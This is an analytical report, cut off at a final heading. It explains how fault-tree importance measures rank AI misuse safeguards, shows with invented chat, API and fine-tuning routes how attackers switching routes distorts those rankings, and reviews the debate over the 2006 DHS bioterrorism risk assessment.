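# How rankings of AI safeguards mislead when misusers adapt

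## How importance measures rank safeguards

An importance measure is a number for how much one part of a system matters to the risk of a particular accident. Engineers compute these numbers from a model of how the accident can happen, then use them to rank the parts and decide where to direct money, inspections and repairs. The practice comes from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Developers of AI systems run several safeguards against misuse, such as filters on harmful requests and checks on who may open an account, and they have to decide which to strengthen first and which they could do without. Importance measures can help them decide, but the standard ones don't account for the fact that a person who means harm, unlike a faulty pump or valve, can look for another way in once the first is closed.

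Quantitative modeling of AI misuse is still new. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on which kind of model suits which class of AI risk. One candidate is the fault tree, which Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend to help analysts decide which pathways to harm they should quantify and mitigate first.

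### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

A fault tree is a diagram that traces one unwanted event back to the combinations of smaller events that can cause it. Engineers put the unwanted event at the top and call it the top event. The basic events, at the bottom, are those the analyst does not break down further, such as a valve sticking or an operator forgetting to reopen it after a test. Gates connect the levels. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, while the event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of them does.

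The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives a simple example. Two pumps send water through a single valve to a reactor, and either pump alone would be enough. The top event, that no water reaches the reactor, happens if the valve fails closed or both pumps fail to run. The tree therefore has an OR gate at the top, and its two inputs are the valve failure and an AND gate that joins the two pump failures.

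A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. The water system has two minimal cut sets, the valve alone and the pair of pumps. These are easy to find by hand in a system of three parts, but some large trees have more than a million minimal cut sets, which analysts find by computer.

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives the usual procedure for calculating the top event's probability, which is to multiply the probabilities of the basic events within each minimal cut set and then add the results. The multiplication assumes that the events are independent. The addition slightly overstates the total because two cut sets can occur at once, but the error is small as long as the probabilities stay below about 0.1. In an invented example, the valve fails with probability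 0.0001 and each pump with probability 0.02. Both pumps fail together with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, so the top event has probability 0.0001 + 0.0004 = 0.0005.

### Four measures and the decisions they serve

Let R be the probability of the top event. Let R(i=1) be that probability recalculated assuming basic event i has occurred, and R(i=0) be that probability recalculated assuming it cannot occur. Four measures are in common use.

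**Birnbaum importance** = R(i=1) − R(i=0)

Z. W. Birnbaum proposed this measure in 1969. It is the rate at which the risk changes as the probability of event i changes (a partial derivative). For the valve it is almost 1, since a closed valve is enough to stop the water. For a pump it is about 0.02, because the failure of one pump matters only if the other has failed too. The formula does not include the event's own probability, which Haugen and Rausand mention as a possible weakness in *Importance of Basic Events*. They also consider the measure well suited to deciding which events need better data. An analyst can start with rough estimates for all events, compute Birnbaum importance, and then look for good data on the events that score high.

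**Fussell-Vesely importance** = (sum of the probabilities of the minimal cut sets that contain event i) / R

Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the present risk that comes from cut sets that include the event. Each pump scores 0.0004 / 0.0005, or 80%, and the valve scores 20%. The scores add up to more than 100% because the two pumps belong to the same cut set. The measure helps analysts decide where to look first, since a few events often account for most of the risk. According to NASA, fewer than 20% of the basic events in many past fault tree analyses contributed more than 90% of the top event's probability.

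**Risk reduction worth** = R / R(i=0)

This measure gives the factor by which the risk would fall if the event could never happen, so no upgrade of that part can reduce the risk by more. A perfect pump would divide the risk in the water system by 5, and a perfect valve would divide it by only 1.25.

**Risk achievement worth** = R(i=1) / R

This measure shows how much the risk rises if the part fails or someone removes it. Losing a pump multiplies the risk by about 40, and losing the valve multiplies it by about 2,000.

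Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined the two worths for separate purposes, the first for choosing improvements and the second for deciding which parts most need reliability assurance and maintenance. These purposes lead to different priorities in the water system. A manager with money for only one upgrade should buy a better pump, but should put the valve first on the inspection schedule, even though it is much more reliable. The valve contributes little to the risk now because it hardly ever fails, and keeping it reliable is very important.

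Rausand warns in *Component Importance* that definitions vary somewhat between authors. NASA describes risk reduction worth and risk achievement worth as differences, a decrease and an increase in probability, and these differences add up to the Birnbaum importance. The rest of this report uses the ratio form, which is the common one in the literature.

Rausand lists helping to relax the requirements on the lowest contributors as one use of such rankings. In American reactor regulation, importance measures have been used to sort components into classes. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the regulator's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), describes one set of thresholds under which a component falls in the high class if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.005 and its risk achievement worth exceeds 2, or if the first exceeds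 0.1, or if the second exceeds 100. The committee called the definition of importance "somewhat arbitrary", observed that components that are insignificant individually can be significant as a group, and noted that nobody knew how the choice of thresholds related to the frequency of core damage. It preferred that analysts calculate a decision's effect on risk directly where they can.

### A service with three routes

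The following example and its figures are invented. A developer offers an AI model as a service and wants to prevent one particular harm, such as a large fraud carried out with the model's help. An attacker, meaning anyone who deliberately tries to cause the harm, has three possible routes. Route A is the chat application that ordinary customers use. Route B is the programming interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. Route C is the fine-tuning service, which lets customers train the model further on their own data.

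Each route has two numbers. The success probability, p, is the chance that an attempt by that route causes the harm, given the safeguards in place. It is 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.1 for C. The attempt share, q, is the fraction of all attempts that take the route, and the developer has observed shares of 72.1%, 26.5% and 1.3%. (These are rounded figures, which is why they fall just short of 100%; the results below come from the unrounded ones.)

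The example can be drawn as a fault tree with an OR gate at the top and three AND gates beneath it, one for each route. Each AND gate joins two basic events: the attempt takes that route, and the safeguards on it fail. Together, these two events form a minimal cut set. A finer tree would give every filter and account check its own basic event, but one safeguard-failure event per route is enough to show how the importance measures behave.

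The risk per attempt is the sum of q times p over the three routes:

R = (0.721 × 0.5) + (0.265 × 0.4) + (0.013 × 0.1) = 0.468

Adding cut set probabilities is normally accurate only when the probabilities are much smaller than these. The sum is still exact here, because each attempt takes only one route and two cut sets can never occur together. Software that treated the three routes as independent would return 0.429, which is too low.

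The measures below apply to the second kind of basic event, the failure of a route's safeguards. They are fixed-probability importances, meaning that the attempt shares stay at their observed values.

| Route | Attempt share (q) | Success probability (p) | Birnbaum importance | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk reduction worth | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, chat application | 72.1% | 0.5 | 0.721 | 77% | 4.36 | 1.77 |
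| B, programming interface | 26.5% | 0.4 | 0.265 | 23% | 1.29 | 1.34 |
| C, fine-tuning service | 1.3% | 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.3% | 1.00 | 1.03 |

Perfect safeguards on route A would remove its contribution of 0.361 and leave a risk of 0.107. Dividing the present risk of 0.468 by 0.107 gives a risk reduction worth of 4.36. If the route's safeguards failed completely, p would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the risk would rise to 0.829, which is 1.77 times the present level. The Birnbaum importance of each route is its attempt share, because that is the rate at which the risk changes with p.

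All four measures put A first, B second and C a distant third, but the measures are not fully independent. When the risk is a sum of cut sets, risk reduction worth equals 1 / (1 − Fussell-Vesely importance), so those two always rank the routes the same way. All four measures also depend on each route's share of attempts. If Route C lost all its safeguards, so that every fine-tuning attempt succeeded, the calculated risk would rise only from 0.468 to 0.480, because so few attempts use that route.

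Perfect safeguards do not exist, so a developer would more likely ask about an achievable improvement. Suppose that the developer can harden any one route, meaning strengthen its safeguards until its success probability p falls to 0.05. Hardening A appears to cut the risk by 69%, to 0.144. Hardening B instead cuts it by 20%, and hardening C by about 0.1%. On these figures, the developer would spend its budget on the chat application and, if it needed savings, would look first to the safeguards on fine-tuning. The reactor thresholds quoted above are consistent with this choice, since they put A and B in the high class but not C, though they may not be meaningful outside a reactor.

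### Whether a safeguard fails and whether anyone tries it

The tree contains two kinds of probability, and both enter the calculation in the same way. The first is the probability that the safeguards hold when somebody tries a route. The developer can study this by having testers attack the service and counting how often they get through. The second is the probability that anybody tries that route, which depends on what attackers want and what other options they have.

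Risk models outside the fault tree tradition make the same distinction. Jackson and colleagues describe Factor Analysis of Information Risk, a widely known cybersecurity framework that estimates the frequency of threat events separately from the vulnerability of the target. They also describe a recent method for AI risk that similarly multiplies the frequency of initiating events by the probability of completing the chain of steps. Problems arise when an analyst changes one quantity and assumes that the other stays the same.

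All the measures above rest on that assumption. NASA compares calculating Birnbaum importance and the two worths to taking a partial derivative, because all other event probabilities stay constant. Haugen and Rausand state the same condition for Birnbaum importance. The assumption is usually fair for machinery. If a pump has a constant failure rate λ, the probability that it fails within a time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which does not depend on the valve. If an engineer fits a better valve, the pump will still fail at the rate set by its design and surroundings. Mission records and life tests provide evidence of that rate.

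Machine components don't always fail independently. A flood can disable both pumps at once, and a pump that takes over the load of a broken one may wear out sooner. Engineers have ways to model these cases. The *Fault Tree Handbook* of Vesely and colleagues tells the analyst to define the second failure as "given" the first wherever the first changes the system. Rausand says that the textbook definition of Birnbaum importance is unusable when components depend on one another. Still, these dependencies come from physics or shared surroundings, and a pump doesn't fail more often because somebody has repaired the valve.

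An attempt share has no such basis, because it summarises decisions made by people who can notice that a route has become harder. Touzet and colleagues point out that attackers facing a model that detects phishing (deceptive messages used to steal passwords and the like) will design their next attempt differently after 100 failures, so a calculation that treats all the attempts as independent and alike will underestimate the risk of an eventual breach. Some analysts doubt that attack probabilities can be estimated the way failure rates are.

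Security engineers already use a convention that doesn't require attempt shares. The attack tree, developed in the 1990s as a counterpart to the fault tree, has an attacker's steps as its basic events. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) points out that the two differ at the OR gate, where a fault tree combines the probabilities of all the branches and an attack tree takes the largest. Among the three routes, the largest success probability is 0.5, for the chat application, so the result is 0.5 however many attackers have used that route in the past. The rule suits an attacker who always finds the best branch, which is itself a strong assumption.

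The fixed-probability figure depends on an assumption at least as strong. The developer measured the shares of attempts when half of those through the chat application succeeded. The risk of 0.144 after hardening is correct only if 72.1% of attempts still go through the application, even though 19 in 20 now fail there and two in five still succeed through the programming interface.

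## What a safeguard is worth when attackers switch routes

When the developer hardens the chat application, the attackers who were using it can keep trying there and fail more often, or they can switch to another route. The new safeguard's value depends on how many do each.

An attempt that stays on route A used to succeed with probability 0.5 and now succeeds with probability 0.05, so its chance of causing the harm falls by 0.45. This is the direct part of the effect. An attempt that moves to route B, the programming interface, goes from 0.5 to 0.4, so its chance falls by only 0.1. Displacement is the movement of attempts to other routes after the defender hardens one. Adding the two parts gives the total effect:

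fall in risk = 0.45 × (share of attempts that stay on A) + 0.1 × (share that move from A to B)

If the 72.1% of attackers who use route A all stay there, the safeguard cuts the risk from 0.468 to 0.144, or by 69%, the same result as when attack probabilities are held fixed. If half of them switch routes, the risk falls to 0.270, a 42% cut, and if they all switch, it falls to 0.396, a 15% cut. Wyss (2022), in *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security*, calls this movement threat shifting, and says that a risk model that takes the probability of attack as an input cannot represent it unless experts re-estimate that probability after each change.

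Displacement can even make a safeguard harmful. Suppose the developer instead lowers the success rate on route B to 0.05. If each route keeps its share of attackers, the risk falls from 0.468 to 0.375. But if all of B's attackers move to the chat application, where half of attempts succeed, the risk rises to 0.495. These attackers had been using a less effective route, perhaps out of habit, and the new safeguard gave them a reason to look for a better one.

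### If every attacker takes the best route

The opposite extreme from fixed shares is an attacker who always takes the route most likely to succeed. This is the attacker's best response, meaning the choice that serves the attacker best given the defenses in place. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, recommends that a defender predict this response to each possible defense and use those predictions to choose a defense, instead of assessing attack probabilities directly.

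Which safeguard is best depends on how we model attacks. In *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems*, Azaiez and Bier (2004) assume that attackers choose the cheapest attack and that the defender tries to maximize the cost of the cheapest attack. They add that some attacks, such as computer attacks, may cost the attacker almost nothing, and that for those it may be more plausible to treat defenses as lowering the chance of success, as the three-route example does.

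In the example, the risk per attempt under best response is the largest success probability, as in an attack tree:

R = max(0.5, 0.4, 0.1) = 0.5

This is a little higher than 0.468 because the 28% of attempts that now use other routes would also go through the chat application. It is also the highest possible value, because an average of the three success probabilities cannot exceed the largest of them, no matter how attackers are split across the routes.

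The value of hardening follows in two steps. Let p₁ be the success probability of the best route and p₂ that of the second best. If the defender cuts p₁ by an amount d, the attacker either stays and succeeds with probability p₁ − d or moves and succeeds with probability p₂, whichever is larger. The risk therefore falls from p₁ to max(p₁ − d, p₂), and

fall in risk = min(d, p₁ − p₂)

Hardening the attackers' best route is worth the amount by which it makes that route less effective, or the gap in effectiveness between that route and the next best one, whichever is smaller. Hardening any other route alone is worth nothing, because attackers can still use the best one.

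Route A has a success probability of 0.5 and route B has 0.4. Hardening A to 0.05 therefore lowers the risk only to 0.4, because attackers switch to B. That is a 20% reduction, compared with 69% in the fixed-probability calculation. Any spending to push A below 0.4, even to zero, is wasted unless the developer also hardens B. Hardening B alone would not reduce the risk at present, but once A is at 0.05 it would reduce the risk by 0.3, because the best remaining route would be C at 0.1.

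Physical security has a version of the same rule. In *Risk-Informed Management of Enterprise Security*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Durán, Wyss and colleagues describe studies that score each attack scenario by the probability that the defenses defeat it. These studies assume that the adversary knows and uses the scenario most likely to succeed, so an improvement counts only to the extent that it raises the lowest score. The researchers warn that fixing a mid-range scenario may leave the overall risk unchanged while easier and more damaging ones remain. Similarly, hardening even a significant percentage of an electricity network may not greatly reduce the power lost in an intelligent attack, according to *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019).

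The gap formula needs good estimates because it subtracts one uncertain number from another. If route B's true success probability were 0.5, hardening A alone would achieve nothing, and if it were 0.3, the benefit would double to 0.2. Success probabilities also depend on who is attacking. Durán and colleagues object to the physical security score partly because a small change in the assumed adversary can alter the score drastically when the system is close to its breaking point.

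### Small improvements to the best route

Fixed shares can also make hardening look less valuable than it is. With fixed shares, cutting A's success probability by d lowers the risk by only 0.721 × d, because 72.1% of attempts use A. Under best response, every attempt uses A as long as it remains the best route, so a small cut lowers the risk by the full d.

A cut of 0.1, for example, is worth 0.072 with fixed shares and 0.1 under best response. Larger cuts add no further benefit under best response, but the fixed-share estimate keeps growing and reaches 0.1 at a cut of about 0.14, where 0.721 × d = 0.1. The fixed-share estimate therefore understates the benefit of hardening A for cuts below 0.14 and overstates it for larger ones. A developer relying on it could wrongly reject a cheap filter that lowers A from 0.5 to 0.42, or wrongly approve an expensive overhaul.

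### Relaxing a safeguard that ranks low

A developer can also use the same ranking to decide where to save money, and here the error can be much larger. The fine-tuning service, route C, came last on all four measures, and with fixed shares, removing all its safeguards would add only 0.012 to the risk. But an attacker who takes the best route would switch to C and succeed every time. The risk would rise from 0.5 to 1, an increase more than 40 times as large.

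Attackers always succeed on a route that has lost its safeguards, so the risk achievement worth is 1 / 0.5 = 2 for each of A, B and C. The table compares the usual measures with their best-response versions, in which attackers choose their best route again after each change.

| Route | Risk reduction worth, fixed shares | Risk reduction worth, best response | Risk achievement worth, fixed shares | Risk achievement worth, best response |
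|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, chat application | 4.36 | 1.25 | 1.77 | 2 |
| B, programming interface | 1.29 | 1 | 1.34 | 2 |
| C, fine-tuning service | 1.00 | 1 | 1.03 | 2 |

Birnbaum importance can be computed as the rate at which risk changes with a route's success probability, or as the full difference R(i=1) − R(i=0). With fixed shares, the two are equal because risk changes in a straight line as the success probability changes. Under best response, the line has a bend, so the two differ. The rate of change is 1 for A and 0 for B and C, while the full difference is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for each of the others. Fussell-Vesely importance also becomes misleading. A scores 100% because all of the present risk comes through it, yet perfect safeguards on A would remove only a fifth of the risk.

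A developer can loosen some safeguards without increasing the best-response risk. If the developer loosened the safeguards on C until 30% of attempts succeeded, the risk would remain at 0.5, since A would still be the better route. Risk rises only once C passes 0.5, and then by the amount above 0.5. C therefore has 0.4 of slack and B has 0.1. But the slack shrinks as the developer hardens the other routes. With A hardened to 0.05, C has only 0.3 left, and with A and B both at 0.05, it has none.

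This matters most when a developer moves resources from one safeguard to another. Suppose it lowers the success probability at A to 0.05 by cutting back on C, where the success probability rises from 0.1 to 0.6. With fixed shares, the risk falls by 68% to 0.150. Under best response, it rises from 0.5 to 0.6, even though both changes follow the original ranking.

A route's share of misuse attempts can depend on its safeguards, so it is a mistake to treat a low share as fixed. The fine-tuning service may attract few attempts partly because its safeguards work. If so, the developer cannot count on the share staying low after removing them.

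For accidents, regulators let a low ranking justify lighter requirements. A rule from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC (2004), allows reactor operators to exempt components of low safety significance from certain special requirements, which give more assurance than normal industrial practice. Draft guidance from NEI, the American nuclear industry's trade association, uses the lower pair of thresholds that ACRS described, but treats a component as potentially significant if it exceeds either one. It also sets a separate threshold for failures that disable several components at once. Route C falls below both of the main thresholds.

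Even for machinery, the guidance does not let analysts rely on a low score alone. They must rerun the model with, for example, human error rates set high and then low, to check that a component does not score low only because of an assumption. An expert panel must also review the result. A developer who borrowed the method would also need to test what happens when attempts move to whichever route has the safeguards it proposes to relax.

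Rankings by observed frequency already exist in computer security. In *How hard can it be?*, Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2024) use MITRE ATT&CK, a public knowledge base of techniques seen in real attacks, to estimate how likely attacks are. In their hypothetical example, attackers used one technique in 77% of the campaigns with a given goal and another in 2%. They suggest that companies can use such figures to set priorities. The figures are attempt shares. As Nicoletti and colleagues acknowledge, the knowledge base does not record how often each technique succeeds, so a company cannot use it to determine whether the 2% technique is rare because it works badly or because the common one is good enough.

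### A step that every route shares

Displacement weakens a safeguard because the attacker can avoid it, but some steps are required on every route. Suppose that all three routes require an account, and that the success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 already include the chance of getting one. If better identity checks halve that chance, the probabilities become 0.25, 0.2 and 0.05. Route A is still the attacker's best option, so the risk falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The risk also halves, from 0.468 to 0.234, if we hold the observed shares fixed.

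The two calculations agree because the shared step multiplies every route by the same factor. The order of the routes doesn't change, so attackers gain nothing by switching. In fault tree terms, the step belongs to every minimal cut set, so its Fussell-Vesely importance is 100%, and the usual measure is a good guide here.

Perfect safeguards on the chat application (route A) alone would lower the best-response risk to 0.4. Identity checks would lower it as much if they stopped one in five of the attackers who now get an account. Similarly, *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* reports that hardening individual assets against terrorism is sometimes less effective than overarching protection such as border security.

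An analyst can miss this by drawing the shared step separately on each route. Tan, Chin and Ling (2026), in *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, give an example in which the attacker can take a slow route that is certain to work, or break through one barrier and then try up to 20 quick options, each with a 10% chance of success. The attacker values an immediate success at 1 and a later one at less. If the model gives each quick option its own copy of the barrier, the attacker's best plan is the slow route, worth 0.0821. But the attacker has to break the barrier only once, so the best plan is actually to break it and work through the quick options, which is worth 0.1769. Copying the barrier therefore makes the attacker's best plan look less than half as valuable as it is, and hides the barrier's importance.

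A step that seems universal may also be avoidable. Attackers who buy or steal existing accounts don't face the identity checks on new ones. If attackers can easily get accounts this way, account creation is only one route among others, and the gap formula applies to it.

### When the assumptions fail

These results assume that attackers know the defenses, can switch freely, cause equal harm by every route and make the same number of attempts whatever the developer does. The conclusions do not all depend on the same assumptions.

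If attackers don't know the defenses, the equality of the risk achievement worths is the first result to fail. An attacker who never learns that the fine-tuning service is unguarded will not move there, so the fixed-probability figure of 1.03 may be about right until attackers find out. Attackers can also know more than the defender. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe two attack plans that both sides initially expect to succeed with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. If the attacker can find out in advance whether the likelier plan will work, there is a 40% chance that the attacker will learn it won't and switch to the other. In their example, concentrating the defense on the likelier plan saves an expected 540,000 lives, while spreading it over both saves 576,000. Protecting the second-best option is then worth something,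 contrary to the gap formula.

Switching may take money, time or the effort of learning a new method. Suppose the attacker minds moving from A to B as much as losing 0.1 of success probability. The attacker will then stay on A until its success probability falls below 0.3, so hardening A to just above 0.3 lowers the risk by almost 0.2, nearly twice the gap between A and B. If the developer hardens A further, to 0.05, the attacker moves to B and the risk goes back up to 0.4. Extra hardening would never raise the risk if switching were no burden to the attacker.

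Unequal harm causes a similar reversal if attackers and the developer judge routes by different measures. Suppose a fraud through B costs its victims twice as much as one through A, and attackers care only about whether they succeed. Hardening A to 0.05 then sends attackers to B and raises the expected harm from 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. If attackers instead seek the greatest expected harm, the gap formula still holds with success probability multiplied by harm in place of success probability. B would already be the attackers' best route, at 0.8, and would be the one to harden.

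The benefit of a safeguard also depends on how many attackers give up when their best option gets worse. If a quarter of them did so after the developer hardened A, 1,000 attempts with a success probability of 0.5 would become 750 with a success probability of 0.4. The expected number of successes would fall from 500 to 300, a 40% reduction, compared with 20% if none gave up. *Benefit cost analysis for counter terrorism*, from CREATE, an American research center on terrorism risk, counts this deterrence as a separate benefit from reduced vulnerability. However, some of these attackers may have gone elsewhere. Durán and colleagues note that an adversary deterred by one facility may attack another. Similarly, a person who gives up on one developer's model may turn to a competitor's, in which case the developer's own risk falls by more than the total risk does.

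Determined attackers may instead make more attempts. Someone who repeats the best route until it works needs two attempts on average when the success probability is 0.5, and two and a half when it is 0.4. If nothing stops them from trying again, hardening A only delays the harm.

The model also allows only one route per attempt, whereas the attackers in the work of Tan and colleagues change course within a single attack as their efforts fail. If an attacker could try all three routes in turn, and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.73. Hardening A to 0.05 would cut this by 33%, hardening B to the same level by 22%, and hardening C by 2%. This is the same order as in the fixed-probability ranking, and hardening a second-best route now helps. The warning about relaxing safeguards still holds, because removing them from any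 one route would raise the chance to 1. The risk achievement worth would again be the same for all three routes, at 1.37.

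## Whether attack probabilities can be estimated like failure rates

A developer who knows that attackers may switch routes could keep the fault tree and ask experts what share of attackers will take each route. The US government assessed bioterrorism risk in much this way in 2006. Criticism of that assessment led to an exchange in the journal *Risk Analysis* over whether an attack probability is the same kind of quantity as a failure rate.

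### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

In 2004 a presidential directive told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess the threat of biological weapons periodically, to guide spending on research and preparedness. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes the first assessment, which covered 28 biological agents and used an event tree. Unlike a fault tree, an event tree branches forward from a first event to the possible outcomes. Several branches were terrorists' choices, such as which target to attack and which pathogen to use. Dozens of experts supplied probabilities, analysts multiplied them along each path, and separate models estimated the casualties. DHS then ranked the agents by risk.

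The method came from reactor safety. In a briefing that DHS (2008) attached to its later defense of the assessment, a contractor called the translation from nuclear accidents to bioterrorism "in general straightforward".

DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the work. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) listed problems ranging from mathematical mistakes to the way the analysts had modeled terrorists' behavior. On the modeling of behavior, the review committee wrote in its draft that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It wanted DHS to model terrorists' goals and work out from those what they would do.

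Parnell and four other members of the committee illustrated the problem with the attacks of September 11, 2001. They argued that experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center and to the use of airliners, and that multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is weaker than the committee's main point, because any scenario becomes improbable if an analyst describes it in enough detail, and the total over all scenarios can still be large. The more serious fault is that the experts' probabilities for attackers' choices stay fixed when the defenses change.

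DHS (2008) replied that the intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they gave their estimates. It also objected that the committee's alternative models assumed that terrorists know which choices will do the most damage, which even the government could not always predict. A realistic model would need data on the consequences that terrorists expect, and DHS said that no such data existed. This objection is fair, and it also applies to the best-response calculation for the three routes, because attackers choose the route they think will succeed and may be wrong.

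At DHS's request, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt polled seven specialists in risk and decision analysis. Five agreed that event trees and related methods were useful for terrorism. The other two had reservations about using these methods alone and wanted to add others. All seven commented on the approach in general, so the poll did not settle whether DHS had applied it well.

### The case for estimating attack probabilities

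Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) turned this defense into a general argument in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They multiply the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the losses if it does. Apart from the losses, this is the same product of q and p as in the three-route example.

Ezell and colleagues start from the view that a probability always measures somebody's degree of belief, given what that person knows. A pump's failure rate is then also a statement of belief, though one with more data behind it. They accept that the conditions behind a terrorism estimate may be harder to spell out, but they see "no fundamental difference" between the two cases.

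To account for adaptation, experts first assess attack probabilities under the present defenses, then reassess them when a new defense comes in. For example, countermeasures against shoulder-fired missiles may deter terrorists from firing the missiles at airliners, so an expert can lower the estimated probability of that attack. Experts also find comparisons easier than absolute figures. They may be unable to say how likely a nuclear attack is within ten years but still be able to judge whether a "dirty bomb" made from hospital material is more likely than an improvised nuclear device.

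Decision makers will also act on some estimate even if nobody writes down a number, and an estimate in words can be worse than a numerical one. In 1951 an American intelligence report called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, told the State Department that he had meant a 65 percent chance, which was much higher than its staff had assumed. When he asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

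Probability theory allows experts to reassess attack probabilities when safeguards change. An expert can estimate that 72% of attackers use the chat application now and that 30% would use it after hardening. The fixed-probability ranking mistakenly used 72% for both situations, and reassessment would correct this.

Ranking upgrades this way is difficult because it can require so much reassessment. To compare three upgrades, the experts must give the present shares and a new set for each upgrade. If the developer can combine ten upgrades freely, there are 1,024 combinations of defenses. Ezell and colleagues also concede that it is next to impossible to find out whether terrorists have noticed a new defense and changed their plans. They therefore suggest showing decision makers the reassessed risks alongside the baseline. A developer who did so would have two rankings and need some other reason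 to choose between them.

### What the attacker knows

Brown and Cox, who had both served on the review committee, published their reply in 2011. Their argument has four steps:

1. Attackers choose on the basis of what they know when they choose.
2. They may know things that the defender doesn't, because they have done their own research or have seen the defender's analysis.
3. What they learn can change which attack they prefer.
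4. A defense built around the defender's single best forecast can therefore do worse than one that allows for the different things attackers may have learned.

Ezell and colleagues could accept the first three. The disagreement is about whether expert estimates already make the allowance in the fourth.

Brown and Cox support it with the earlier example of two attack plans. (Their plans A and B are unrelated to routes A and B.) Both sides initially believe that plan A would succeed with probability 0.3 and plan B with probability 0.6. Without a defense, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from its success to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts them to 200,000. The attacker can carry out only one plan and cares only about whether it succeeds. Because the defenses reduce deaths but not the chance of success,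 they don't affect the attacker's choice, so the example involves no displacement.

If the attacker learns nothing more, plan B is the obvious choice. Defending B alone saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defense saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000, so the forecast that B is certain leads to the right decision.

Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B will work. With probability 0.6 the answer is yes, and the attacker uses it. With probability 0.4 the answer is no, and the attacker turns to plan A, which succeeds three times in ten. Defending B alone still saves 540,000 lives on average, but splitting the defense now saves more:

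(0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000

The table gives the expected deaths that remain.

| Defense | Attacker cannot test plan B | Attacker can test plan B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 |
| Plan A only | 600,000 | 612,000 |
| Plan B only | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Both, lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The probability that the attacker uses plan A has risen from 0 to 0.4 only because the attacker has better information. The defender has learned nothing about the target, and neither plan has become easier. Better information doesn't always change the attacker's choice. If research could only move the estimate for B to 0.4 or 0.8, and the estimate for A to 0.25 or 0.35, the attacker would choose B whatever the research showed, and the defender should protect B alone.

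A third possibility is that the attacker can test both plans. Brown and Cox assume that the attacker then uses A if it will work, uses B if only B will work, and otherwise does nothing. The attack probabilities become 0.3 for A and 0.42 for B. In the other 28% of cases, both plans would fail, so there is no attack. Because the attacker sometimes holds back, Brown and Cox call this the lowest risk to the defender. But this attacker succeeds more often than one who can test nothing, despite making fewer attempts, so expected deaths without any defense are 720,000 rather than 600,000.

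The example is a good argument against forecasting an attacker's choice without asking what the attacker can find out, but it does not show that attack probabilities cannot be estimated. A defender who knew that plan B could be tested could estimate the figures of 0.6 and 0.4. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what attackers may learn, and urge them to do it.

The choice is harder when the defender doesn't know whether the attacker can test plan B. Let r be the probability that the attacker can. Defending B alone saves 540,000 lives either way, while splitting the defense saves 480,000 + 96,000 × r, so splitting is better if r is above 62.5%. Ezell and colleagues would presumably ask experts to estimate r. Brown and Cox doubt that the defender can always justify one number, and would choose the defense with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. Here they would split the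 defense, because its worst case is 144,000 deaths, compared with 180,000 for defending B alone.

### What past attacks reveal

Estimating attack probabilities from records of past attacks instead of opinion can still mislead a defender. Brown and Cox give an invented set of records that would lead a defender to harden the wrong target, because the defender sees only the totals, while the attackers know that some of them are elite and some are ordinary.

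| Attackers | Successes, type A attacks | Successes, type B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is easier for both groups of attackers, although type A looks four times as dangerous in the bottom row. B's overall success rate is low only because ordinary attackers make nearly all the type B attempts. If the defender hardened A and every attacker moved to B, applying B's overall rate to the same 2,111 attempts would predict about 230 successes. Applying each group's own rate gives about 1,030, compared with 615 now.

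The example doesn't explain why elite attackers who know that B is easier have used A in almost every attempt, and the 91% is based on 11 attempts. The statistical point still holds, because an observed success rate depends on who chose the route as well as on its safeguards, and hardening another route can change who chooses this one. A developer can reduce this problem by having the same testers attack every route.

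Observed success rates also depend on attackers' patience, even when the defenses are the same. Suppose that the chance of success varies from day to day, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and that attackers can see it. Those who act whenever it is above 0.5 will succeed in 75% of their attempts, while those who wait until it is above 0.9 will succeed in 95% but will wait ten days on average instead of two.

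### Rankings that attackers can read

In the examples so far the defender's analysis could be secret. If attackers can read it, the ranking itself may change what they do.

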